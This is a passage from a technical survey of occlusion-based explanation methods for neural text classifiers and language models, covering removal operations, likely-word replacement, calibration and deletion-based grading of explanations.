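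For the LSTM, blanking seven consecutive words instead of one raised the hybrid-document scores from 74% to 93% on Yelp and from 60% to 74% on newsgroups, but lowered the agreement score from 86% to 63%. Longer stretches can remove several redundant clues together, which helps in a hybrid document, but they also spread credit over neighbouring words. This does little harm when any word from the right sentence counts as a hit, but it is a serious problem when only the subject counts.

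The QGRU is an exception. Its Yelp score fell to 61%, below random choice, when the blanks covered three words, and rose to 77% when they covered seven. There is no obvious reason for this.

The contrast between the tests is even clearer with LIMSSE, a method introduced by Poerner and colleagues that removes nearly all of the text. It runs the classifier on 3,000 random stretches of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. Its best version picked a correct word in 83% to 94% of hybrid documents for the recurrent networks. In the agreement test, it found the subject 62% to 67% of the time, about as often as choosing the last word. Poerner and colleagues expected this, because a six-word sample can't reveal a dependency that spans more than six words.

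These scores rely on assumptions about what the networks used. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. Both tests also depend only on the highest-scoring word. A heatmap that gives the right word the top score still counts as correct if it also gives large scores to irrelevant words, so the tests would not detect distractor scores like those in the subtraction task.

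### Captions with a word left out

Kádár and colleagues applied deletion to a network that reads image captions. One GRU, called Visual, uses the caption to predict a vector that represents the corresponding image. A second GRU, called Textual, reads the same caption and predicts each next word. The omission score measures how much the direction of the final state changes when a word is removed.

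To illustrate the scores, they looked up the image that best matched Visual's prediction before and after deleting the most important word. For one caption, that word was "pizza". The full caption retrieved a pizza on a plate, and the caption without "pizza" retrieved a dining table with salad-like dishes. For another, "baby" and "bed" scored highest, with a smaller score for "laptop". The full caption retrieved a baby sitting on a bed with a laptop. Without "baby", it retrieved a man lying on a bed.

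The second image in each pair shows the network's response to a different caption, though it is easy to misread as a picture of what the removed word contributed. The second caption didn't mention a man. The man appeared because the network's best match for a caption about a bed happened to have a man in it. Kádár and colleagues themselves say that removing "pizza" promotes "salad" and "bowl" to the main theme, which describes the new role those words take on in the shortened caption.

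The two images show that the word made a difference, and roughly what kind. But the change from a baby to a man depends on what the network associates with beds and which images were available, as well as on the removal of "baby". A different photo collection might have produced an empty bed or a cat, although the omission score would have been the same.

The omission score is also limited because parts of Visual's final state can raise it without affecting the predicted image. The prediction is a linear function of that state, and it doesn't depend on those parts.

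Averaged over many captions, Visual was most sensitive to the removal of nouns, then adjectives, then verbs, while Textual was sensitive to the removal of most kinds of words. The words that Kádár and colleagues examined closely scored high when they were the subject of a sentence but low when they came second in a pair joined by "and", as "baby" does in "a cow and its baby eating grass".

Modifiers such as "clock" in "clock tower" usually scored low, but "water" was an exception. Kádár and colleagues explain that "water" often changes the appearance of what the next word names, as in "water balloon" or "water skiing". Deleting "water" from "water skiing" leaves "skiing", which suggests snow. The high score correctly measures the effect of removing the word, but much of it reflects the new meaning of "skiing".

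Omission scores also depended on a word's position. In Textual, words near the end of the caption scored higher, which Kádár and colleagues expected because they measured the network's state at the end. Visual gave extra weight to the first words, which in a caption usually name the main object. The researchers also replaced Visual's GRU with a sum of word vectors, which ignores word order. Knowing a word's position and grammatical role improved predictions of its omission score only a little for the sum, but more for the GRU, which suggests that the GRU treats the same word differently in different contexts.

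### Newer language models

Results from small LSTMs and GRUs may not carry over to the recurrent layers in current language models, whose gates work differently. The closest recent evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared seven explanation methods, including one that masks parts of the prompt separately. They used Qwen3-8B, a transformer without recurrent memory.

Separate masking recovered little of the relevant text. In one set of tasks, the model had to look up values for several keys hidden among distractors. Each method could select 10% of the prompt, so choosing at random would recover about 10% of the relevant text. Separate masking recovered 39.1% with two keys, 9.0% with four and 1.0% with eight. DeltaTrace, the method Liang and colleagues propose, recovered 67.2%, 47.2% and 13.6% for the same numbers of keys. In tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments,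 separate masking averaged 30.0% and DeltaTrace averaged 87.8%.

Redundancy may be part of the reason, though Liang and colleagues do not discuss this. They score a fixed response, and the model receives the earlier part of that response as input when it predicts the rest. Once the response has restated a fact from the prompt, masking that fact in the prompt may have little effect on the predictions that follow.

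Liang and colleagues compared only DeltaTrace and one other method on Qwen3.5-9B, which does have recurrent layers, and neither method scores tokens by removing them one at a time. I found no test from 2025 or 2026 of single-token occlusion on a recurrent or state-space language model. A low-compute first test would be to run the arithmetic task on a small Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 network, with both blanking and deletion.

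## Unfamiliar inputs and likely replacements

The subtraction networks had never received an all-zero step before occlusion, and networks that were equally good at subtraction responded to it very differently. A text classifier has the same problem when removing a token leaves it with broken text. Removing a token can also change the question, which is a separate problem because it can happen even when the shortened text is ordinary.

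### Outputs that training never settled

Training adjusts a network's outputs on the texts in its training set. For an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike any of those texts, the output can depend largely on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in masked words, to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. The person then occludes the only word in each input by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every word's score therefore depends on the output for a lone mask token, but training on the dictionary didn't specify what that output should be.

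Suppose the network gives "fine" a 0.6 probability of being positive. If its output for the mask token is 0.2, "fine" scores 0.4 and seems to support "positive". Training with a different random seed might change the mask token's output to 0.9, and "fine" would then score −0.3. The words would rank the same in both runs because all the scores shift by the same amount, but some of the signs would change.

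Critics of occlusion often say that nobody can tell whether an output fell because the input lost information or because it looked strange. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model, because replacing part of the input did change that model's output, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people misread the score. People expect it to reflect what the network learned from data about a word, but it partly reflects the random seed and the designer's choices. The score still correctly shows how the output changes when the word is removed, but few readers of a heatmap want to know how a network responds to a mask token.

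### Confident answers to broken questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that networks often stay confident when they read strange inputs. Such inputs would do less harm if the networks became unsure. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word whose absence should lower the probability of the original answer least, as long as the answer stays the same. They estimated these effects from gradients, which selected the same words as running the model without each word in turn. They also searched over several removal orders at once to find the shortest possible remaining inputs.

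"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" applied input reduction to three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The paper shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA and only the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, picture and first sentence intact.

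| Task | Original text | What remained | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | 0.78, 0.91 |
| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | 0.977, 0.706 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | 0.827, 0.819 |

The remainders averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. People did much worse on them than on the originals. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD, and their accuracy from 76.1% to 40.6% on VQA. When Feng and colleagues showed people a remainder next to an equally short version made by removing words at random, they had no clear preference.

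The three examples differ in how unreasonable the model's answer was. A picture of a yellow flower and the word "flower" reasonably suggest the answer "yellow", so the model may have relied on the picture. The SNLI answer is harder to justify, because the model predicted that "dancing" contradicted the first sentence, which describes a man and a woman dancing in the street.

Another SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph gives practice sites for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the question. Without that word, the question could refer to either team, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the model, and say that occlusion would expose it by leaving "Broncos" unhighlighted. Occlusion would miss the same fault if it appeared only after several words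 were removed.

The scores of the remaining words can also change abruptly during a reduction. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the removal of a seemingly unimportant word. This can happen when a word scores low because its large interaction terms cancel, since removing the word also removes those terms from the other words' scores.

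Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, report a similar case from medicine. They trained a transformer on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They then wrote a short note about an invented patient with chest pain and made 500 versions of it, each with a random set of words masked. The explanation method LIME creates such versions and fits a linear model to the outputs. The transformer gave "long stay" a probability above 0.75 for 86 of the 500 versions (17.2%). One version scored 0.778 although it was missing the word "chest", the shortness of breath and most of the treatment plan.

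This demonstration supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Miok and colleagues don't report the model's output for the intact note. If that was about 0.8, a score of 0.778 would mean only that the missing words mattered little. The intact note was also unlike the training data, which were much longer summaries about patients with kidney stones. The remaining text still mentioned a 65-year-old, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, which a person might also associate with a long stay.

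### Calibration under removal

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it gives a class a probability of 80%, that class should be correct 80% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how miscalibrated classifiers are on inputs with some features altered, and how this affects explanations.

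Let $f_S$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values and something else replaces the rest. Let $v(S)$ be the average improvement in the model's log loss compared with replacing everything. Decker and colleagues prove that

$$v(S) = D(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term measures how far the output is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$ when everything is replaced. The second is the information the outputs carry about the correct class $Y$, and the third is their calibration error. Poor calibration therefore makes a set of features look less useful than it would if judged only by the information in the outputs.

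This result concerns averages over a whole dataset. For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues prove only a loose bound on the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model. With 95% probability, this mean squared difference is at most 4.9 plus twice the largest calibration error. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can't exceed 4 even without the bound.

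The experiments are more informative, although they cover tabular data and images, not text. The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on intact inputs. For an image transformer with parts of the picture set to zero, this raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX, the method Decker and colleagues propose, groups inputs by the share of features replaced and uses a separate number for each group. It lowered the error to 0.008. ReCalX also made the explanations more stable under tiny changes to the input. For one image network, it reduced the average instability of scores from feature ablation, which is close to occlusion, from 0.965 to 0.825.

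For single-token occlusion, such a correction can do less than these figures suggest. Every altered version of a text is missing the same share of its tokens, so ReCalX divides all their logits by the same number. With two classes, this can change the size and sign of the probability scores but not the ranking of the tokens. If blanking ranks a comma above "funny", the comma will still rank higher after recalibration. This follows from the method's definition, though Decker and colleagues don't discuss it.

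### Putting a likely word in the gap

A more direct remedy is to avoid broken text altogether. Instead of leaving a gap, the researcher fills it with words that could plausibly have stood there and averages the outputs. Let $x_{t \leftarrow w}$ be the text with word $w$ at position $t$, and let $p(w \mid x_{\setminus t})$ be a language model's probability for $w$ given the other words. The replacement score is

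$$R_t^{\text{rep}} = S_c(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus t})\, S_c(x_{t \leftarrow w}).$$

The table uses the sentence "it is not a funny film" as an example, and the output is the probability of "negative". All the numbers are invented.

| Word in place of "not" | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| such | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
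| also | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.0120 |
| really | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| still | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0070 |
| hardly | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |

The products add up to 0.32, so "not" scores 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63. If the classifier gave "it is a funny film" a probability of 0.06, deletion would give "not" a score of 0.89. The replacement score is lower mainly because the language model puts "not" back a quarter of the time, which leaves the classifier's probability unchanged.

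The next table uses the simple tasks from earlier sections to show what replacement achieves when nothing else goes wrong. It assumes a perfect classifier and treats all symbols that produce a valid string as equally likely. These calculations are not from a cited paper.

| String | Deletion scores | Replacement scores |
|---|---|---|
| `[([]` | 0, 1, undefined, 1 | 0, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 |
| `acb` | 1, 0, 1 | 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
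| `aab` | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3/4 |
| `1011` | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Replacement helps most in the bracket task, where every altered string now has a correct answer and the open round bracket gets the highest score, as it should. In the parity task, the 0 now gets the same score as each 1, because changing the symbol in any position would change the answer. But the two a's in `aab` score 0, as they do under deletion.

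Replacement would also solve the subtraction task, at least for a network that subtracts perfectly. Every sequence contains two relevant numbers, so a plausible substitute for one of them is another relevant number. If the average relevant number is $m$, the scores are

$$R_a = (n_a - n_b) - (m - n_b) = n_a - m, \qquad R_b = (n_a - n_b) - (n_a - m) = m - n_b.$$

These scores correlate perfectly with the two numbers, with the right signs, and they add up to the answer. A distractor scores 0 because another distractor replaces it. The conflict that limited occlusion on this task disappears because the altered sequence always contains both numbers. However, each score now measures a number relative to the average, so a first number equal to $m$ scores 0 however large it is.

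### Tests on text classifiers

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) introduced this method for text under the name OLM. Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 substitutes for each word from BERT and used versions of RoBERTa, another transformer, as the classifiers. They tested three tasks: MNLI, which resembles SNLI; SST-2, which labels film-review sentences as positive or negative; and CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

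Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with deleting a word and with replacing it with an unknown-word token. The correlation between OLM's scores and those from deletion averaged 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA. Correlations with the unknown-word token were slightly lower. The scores therefore depend heavily on how a word is removed, but these correlations can't establish which method gives the better explanation, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test exists. The low correlation on CoLA is unsurprising, because deleting a word often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, while a language model tends to choose replacements that keep it grammatical. Harbecke's master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), treats CoLA as a corner case.

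One of their examples is the negative review sentence "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". OLM gives "forced" a high score, but deletion gives it a low one. Among the substitutes, "cold" and "old" left the probability of "negative" at about 1, while "warm", "nice" and "perfect" reduced it to less than 0.001. So "forced" scored high under OLM because some of its substitutes were words of praise. It scored low under deletion because the classifier seems to classify the sentence as negative even without the word.

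Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) independently proposed nearly the same method in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They also used BERT for the substitutes, but measured the change in log odds instead of probability and skipped substitutes with a probability below 0.00001. Their classifiers included a bidirectional LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and BERT.

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890. The odds fell by a factor of nearly 6, which gives the comma a score of about 2.5 on Kim and colleagues' scale. Replacing the comma with "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977. Using likely replacements also showed that "bit" softened "disappointing" in two negative reviews, which padding did not show. Kim and colleagues explain that other words in place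 of "bit", such as "very", might have been more assertive.

They replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability. Over 700 sentences, the average area (lower is better) was 0.497 for the replacement score, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zeros. But the test also took its replacement words from BERT, so it measured almost exactly the effect that the replacement score estimates. *Double Trouble* (2021) argues against using masked language models such as BERT to explain a text classifier in this way.

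Kim and colleagues also used SST-2's human sentiment labels for individual words. In positive sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 72% of the positive words with replacement and 64% with blanking. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with replacement and 0.175 with blanking. The result for neutral words is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them, such as "to" and "the", are easy to predict. Replacement gives a predictable word a low score whether or not the classifier relied on it.

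*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME creates, leaving the other words unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to change it. A linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then gives each word a score.

Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with the words that people had marked as important in 150 sentences, 50 from each of three datasets. One of the datasets, HateXplain, contains hateful and offensive posts. The measure in the table is the probability that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5.

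| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

Mihaila and colleagues emphasize improvements over LIME of 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA, but LIME did worse than chance on both. Broken text can't be the whole reason, because SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also deletes tokens and stayed above 0.5. LIME-LLM is also more likely to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so some of its agreement with people may come from how it selects words and not from the classifier. A classifier may also rely on words that nobody would mark, and an accurate explanation would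 then do badly on this test.

### Series of measurements

Recurrent networks also read series of measurements, such as a hospital patient's heart rate and blood pressure. Zero is an even worse substitute here than in text, because a heart rate of zero has its own meaning. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) proposes FIT, a method that estimates how much of the change in a model's prediction each observation accounts for. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the model's actual prediction with the one it would make with that observation but not the rest.

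Suppose a new set of readings raises a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 60% (invented figures). A heart rate reading that would have raised the risk to 50% on its own accounts for most of the change, while a temperature reading that would have left it at 20% accounts for none. Tonekaboni and colleagues also argue that an explanation must allow for shifts in the predictions over time. They report that FIT identified the important observations in simulated and clinical data better than earlier methods did.

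FIT keeps one observation and hides the others, which is the reverse of usual occlusion. An observation can therefore score high even if it duplicates another, but may score low if it matters only in combination with others. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which cites FIT, builds on the idea of keeping only as much of the input as the prediction needs.

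### What replacement cannot repair

The sum in the replacement formula includes the original word, which contributes no difference. Separating it from the others gives

$$R_t^{\text{rep}} = \big(1 - p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})\big)\big(S_c(x) - \bar S\big),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average output over the other substitutes. For "not" in the example, this is 0.75 × (0.95 − 0.112) = 0.63, as before. If the output is a probability, a word that the language model predicts with 98% certainty can't score more than 0.02 in either direction.

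Such a word may still decide the classifier's answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language model fills the last position of "I give it two thumbs up" with "up" at a probability of 0.95 and "down" at 0.05. If the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.98 with "up" and 0.03 with "down", then "up" scores only 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, even though the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on it. Harbecke and Alt interpret the score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. The low score is right by that standard, because the rest of the sentence already makes "up" predictable, but it is wrong as a measure of how much the classifier relied on the word.

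Fluent substitutes can also change the task. "It is such a funny film" is an ordinary sentence with the opposite sentiment to the original, so the score for "not" still depends on what "funny" means without a negation. A substitute can instead add a negation. For the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", one of BERT's suggestions was "not", which lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.457. BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it changed the average by about 0.001, but a more likely negation would have raised the comma's score simply because the comma kept the negation out.

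Finally, the score now depends on the language model as well as the classifier. If a different language model gave "not" a probability of 0.60 in the first example and shared the rest among the other words in the same proportions, the score would fall from 0.63 to 0.34 with no change to the classifier. LIME-LLM's results also vary with the language model. On SST-2, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 lowered its agreement with people from 0.681 to 0.578, well below the score for integrated gradients. Harbecke and Alt also warn that a language model can write sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

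### Training on incomplete texts

Another way to make altered inputs familiar is to include them in training. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The models handled incomplete texts much better, and Hase and colleagues found that this training helped far more than choosing a better removal operation. People then use the retrained classifier and explain it, instead of fine-tuning a separate one only to evaluate explanations.

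After "not" is removed, "a funny film" keeps the label "negative", which may seem odd for a single text. Because the network sees many texts, its best prediction for an incomplete one is the proportion of each label among all the texts that could have left that remainder. That proportion is an average over the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how often they occur there. If training fully succeeded, the score would therefore equal the replacement score from a perfect language model. (This argument is not from Hase and colleagues.) The second model is no longer necessary, but a predictable word like "up" would still score close to zero.

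The argument requires that the network can detect that something is missing. A blank or a mask token marks the gap, but deleting "not" from "not a funny film" leaves "a funny film", which is also a complete text. The network has to give the same answer whether that text came from a deletion or was written as praise, so training on deletions would make it less sure about genuine praise.

How much text is removed also matters. Removing one word from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of it, which falls between the intact texts and the heavily cut ones that Hase and colleagues used. Training on texts with single tokens missing would match occlusion more closely.

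Feng and colleagues took the opposite approach to labels, fine-tuning their models to be as uncertain as possible on the words left after input reduction while keeping the usual training on intact texts. Accuracy barely changed, and the average remainder grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA. The models still kept their original answers on very short remainders, so the fine-tuning only reduced the problem.

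### Removing whole phrases and fields

A word is often too small to remove cleanly. Removing "chronic" from "chronic kidney disease" changes the diagnosis instead of deleting it, as removing the whole phrase would. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) proposes MExGen, which starts with large units such as sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases, and the most important phrases into words. The model therefore runs fewer times, and most removals take out a complete unit.

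Their illustration uses a short biography of the singer Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, the model answers that the context doesn't give her birthplace, and the similarity to the original answer drops to 0.01. Shortening that sentence to "Born in Houston" leads the model to answer that she was born in Houston, with a similarity of 0.4. That answer is still correct, so the drop from 1 to 0.4 reflects the wording of the answer more than the birthplace.

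*TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that classify table rows written as text, such as `age:50 workclass:private`. Removing the 5 from `age:50` would leave an age of 0, which is a valid number but an absurd value here. TabSHAP instead removes a field's name and value together. It then compares the model's outputs on many sets of fields that include that field with its outputs on many sets that don't.

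On income and heart disease data, removing fields in the order of their TabSHAP scores lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them at random or in the order ranked by XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Neither comparison shows that removing whole fields is better than removing single tokens. A row without an age may also be unfamiliar to a model trained on complete rows.

Removing larger units prevents some changes to the question, but not all. Removing the closed pair from `[([]` as a unit leaves the answer unchanged, as it should, and a person can recognize such a pair in advance. The clause "although the critics hated it" is also a natural unit, but removing it may change how the rest of a review reads. Larger units also give less precise explanations. In the agreement test by Poerner and colleagues, longer blanks made it harder to find the subject of the verb.

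### Text that the model wrote itself

A language model generates each token in response to the earlier ones, so removing an early token leaves later ones that might never have followed without it. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) distinguishes between recalculating the probability of the original text after a removal and letting the model generate new text, which measure different things. The first method keeps the original answer in place and can therefore understate the prompt's importance, as it may have done in the tests by Liang and colleagues. In Nguyen's experiment with integrated gradients, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution for the next token, and the question received 25%. Resampling avoids keeping the original answer by discarding everything after the altered point and generating it again, several times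 if the model samples tokens randomly, so the new text doesn't have to follow from something that was removed. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use a resampling method in *Thought Anchors* to measure how much individual sentences matter in a language model's reasoning. The resulting score is broader than one from single-token occlusion because it includes every later difference the removal led to, and estimating it takes many runs for each sentence.

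## Grading explanations by deleting tokens

Outside of toy tasks, researchers rarely know the right explanation, so they usually grade a method by deleting the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. Because this is occlusion with several tokens removed at once, destroyed context can distort the grade as it distorts an occlusion score.

### Deleting the top tokens or keeping only those

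*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer, turned this idea into two standard measures. Both start by ranking the tokens and selecting the top ones, such as the top 20%. If $r$ is the selected group, the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P_c(x) - P_c(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the selected tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other tokens, so lower is better, despite the name.

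Both measures work for the additive classifier in the first section, which gave "a truly funny film" a 0.924 probability of being positive. Deleting "funny" lowers the probability to 0.646, for a comprehensiveness of 0.278. Keeping only "funny" gives 0.900, for a sufficiency of 0.024. Selecting "film" instead gives a comprehensiveness of −0.007 and a sufficiency of 0.374, both worse.

Many papers delete tokens one after another and record the output after each deletion, which avoids choosing a cutoff. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-ranked tokens are deleted first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are deleted first.

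### How a wrong selection can get perfect marks

The parity task shows how these measures can fail even with a perfect classifier. (The examples here are not from a cited paper.) The string `1011` has three 1s, an odd number, so the output is 1. If an explanation has to select two tokens, it should select two 1s, because the 0 doesn't affect the count.

| Tokens selected | Output after deleting them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
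|---|---|---|---|---|
| two 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one 1 and the 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right selection gets the worst possible score on both tests, and the wrong one gets a perfect score. This happens even though all the shortened strings are valid and the classifier answers them correctly, because deleting one 1 changes the answer and deleting another changes it back.

Recording the output after every deletion doesn't fix this. Deleting the three 1s and then the 0 gives outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting a 1, then the 0, then the other 1s gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the two orders have the same average.

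Double negatives in English can also make deletion tests misgrade explanations. In the invented review "it is never not funny", "funny" matters most, followed by "never" and "not". Deleting both negations leaves "it is funny", which is still positive, while deleting "it" and "never" leaves "is not funny", which is negative. An explanation that selects a pronoun and one negation therefore gets a better grade than one that selects both negations.

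### A scale with occlusion at 100%

Arras and colleagues ran a word-removal test on 1,849 film-review sentences of at least ten words. They used a bidirectional LSTM that classified each sentence with one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. They scored each word for the correct label and deleted up to three words per sentence. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy rose.

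They put the results on a scale where deleting random words counts as 0% and following the occlusion scores for probability counts as 100%. They chose this scale because occlusion computes its scores much as the test does, by removing words and tracking the change in the prediction.

| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
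| Relevance propagation, all to signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient, squared | 35 | −18 |

This way of grading is circular, as Arras and colleagues' own reasoning implies. If the test removed one word the same way occlusion does and measured probability, no method could beat occlusion, because occlusion's top-scoring word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the probability most. The actual test differs slightly, in that it measures accuracy, deletes words where occlusion blanks them, and removes up to three words, which may interact. But a method still gets a high grade mainly by predicting the effect of removing words.

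The two occlusion rows use the same network and the same blanks, and differ only in whether they use the logit or the probability. That choice alone halves the grade when the lowest-scoring words are deleted first. Arras and colleagues explain that the logit score ignores the other classes. Correcting a wrong answer depends on how the classes compare, so the probability score suits this test better.

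The 97% for relevance propagation is more informative than occlusion's own grade, because relevance propagation removes nothing and nobody tuned it to the test. In these reviews, the words it rated most relevant were usually also the ones whose removal did the most damage. That agreement would be unlikely if removing a word often changed the meaning of the rest of the review.

Arras and colleagues also tried blanking the selected words instead of deleting them, and got similar results. This suggests that the choice between blanking and deleting doesn't have a large effect in ordinary sentiment data, at least when no more than three words are removed from a sentence of ten or more. Both versions of the test selected words using scores computed by blanking, so the results don't show that scores computed by deletion would select the same words. The results are also averages, so large differences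 in individual sentences could cancel out.

A method can also optimize its deletion test score directly. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites earlier work that did this and found deletion orders that changed the prediction as much as possible without explaining the model's behaviour. Hao's ablation test had a similar weakness, since occlusion scored well on the automaton network even though its heatmaps were misleading.

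### Random tokens as a control

If cutting up a text damages every prediction, even a random selection will seem important. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. Theirs is a sufficiency test. It keeps the top 20% of the tokens and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})},$$

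where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The two words retain 0.22 of the original 0.28, or 79%. If that is more than 46 of the 50 random selections retain, the win rate is 92%. A win rate of 50% is what chance would give.

Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the other 80% of the tokens or replaced them with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that strongly indicate a label. They called the replacement "retrieval infill". They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using explanations based on attention weights and on gradients. They didn't test occlusion scores, so their results concern the grading method.

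The table gives win rates for the attention explanations on two datasets. e-SNLI uses the same task as SNLI, described in the previous section. IMDB consists of long film reviews.

| Model | e-SNLI: deletion | e-SNLI: infill | IMDB: deletion | IMDB: infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
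| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the same explanations score far better than chance under deletion and worse than chance under infill. The gradient explanations scored 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under infill, so which method looks better also depends on the operation. Qwen's win rate on e-SNLI is about 77% under both operations. On the long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades it severely, while infill keeps its length natural.

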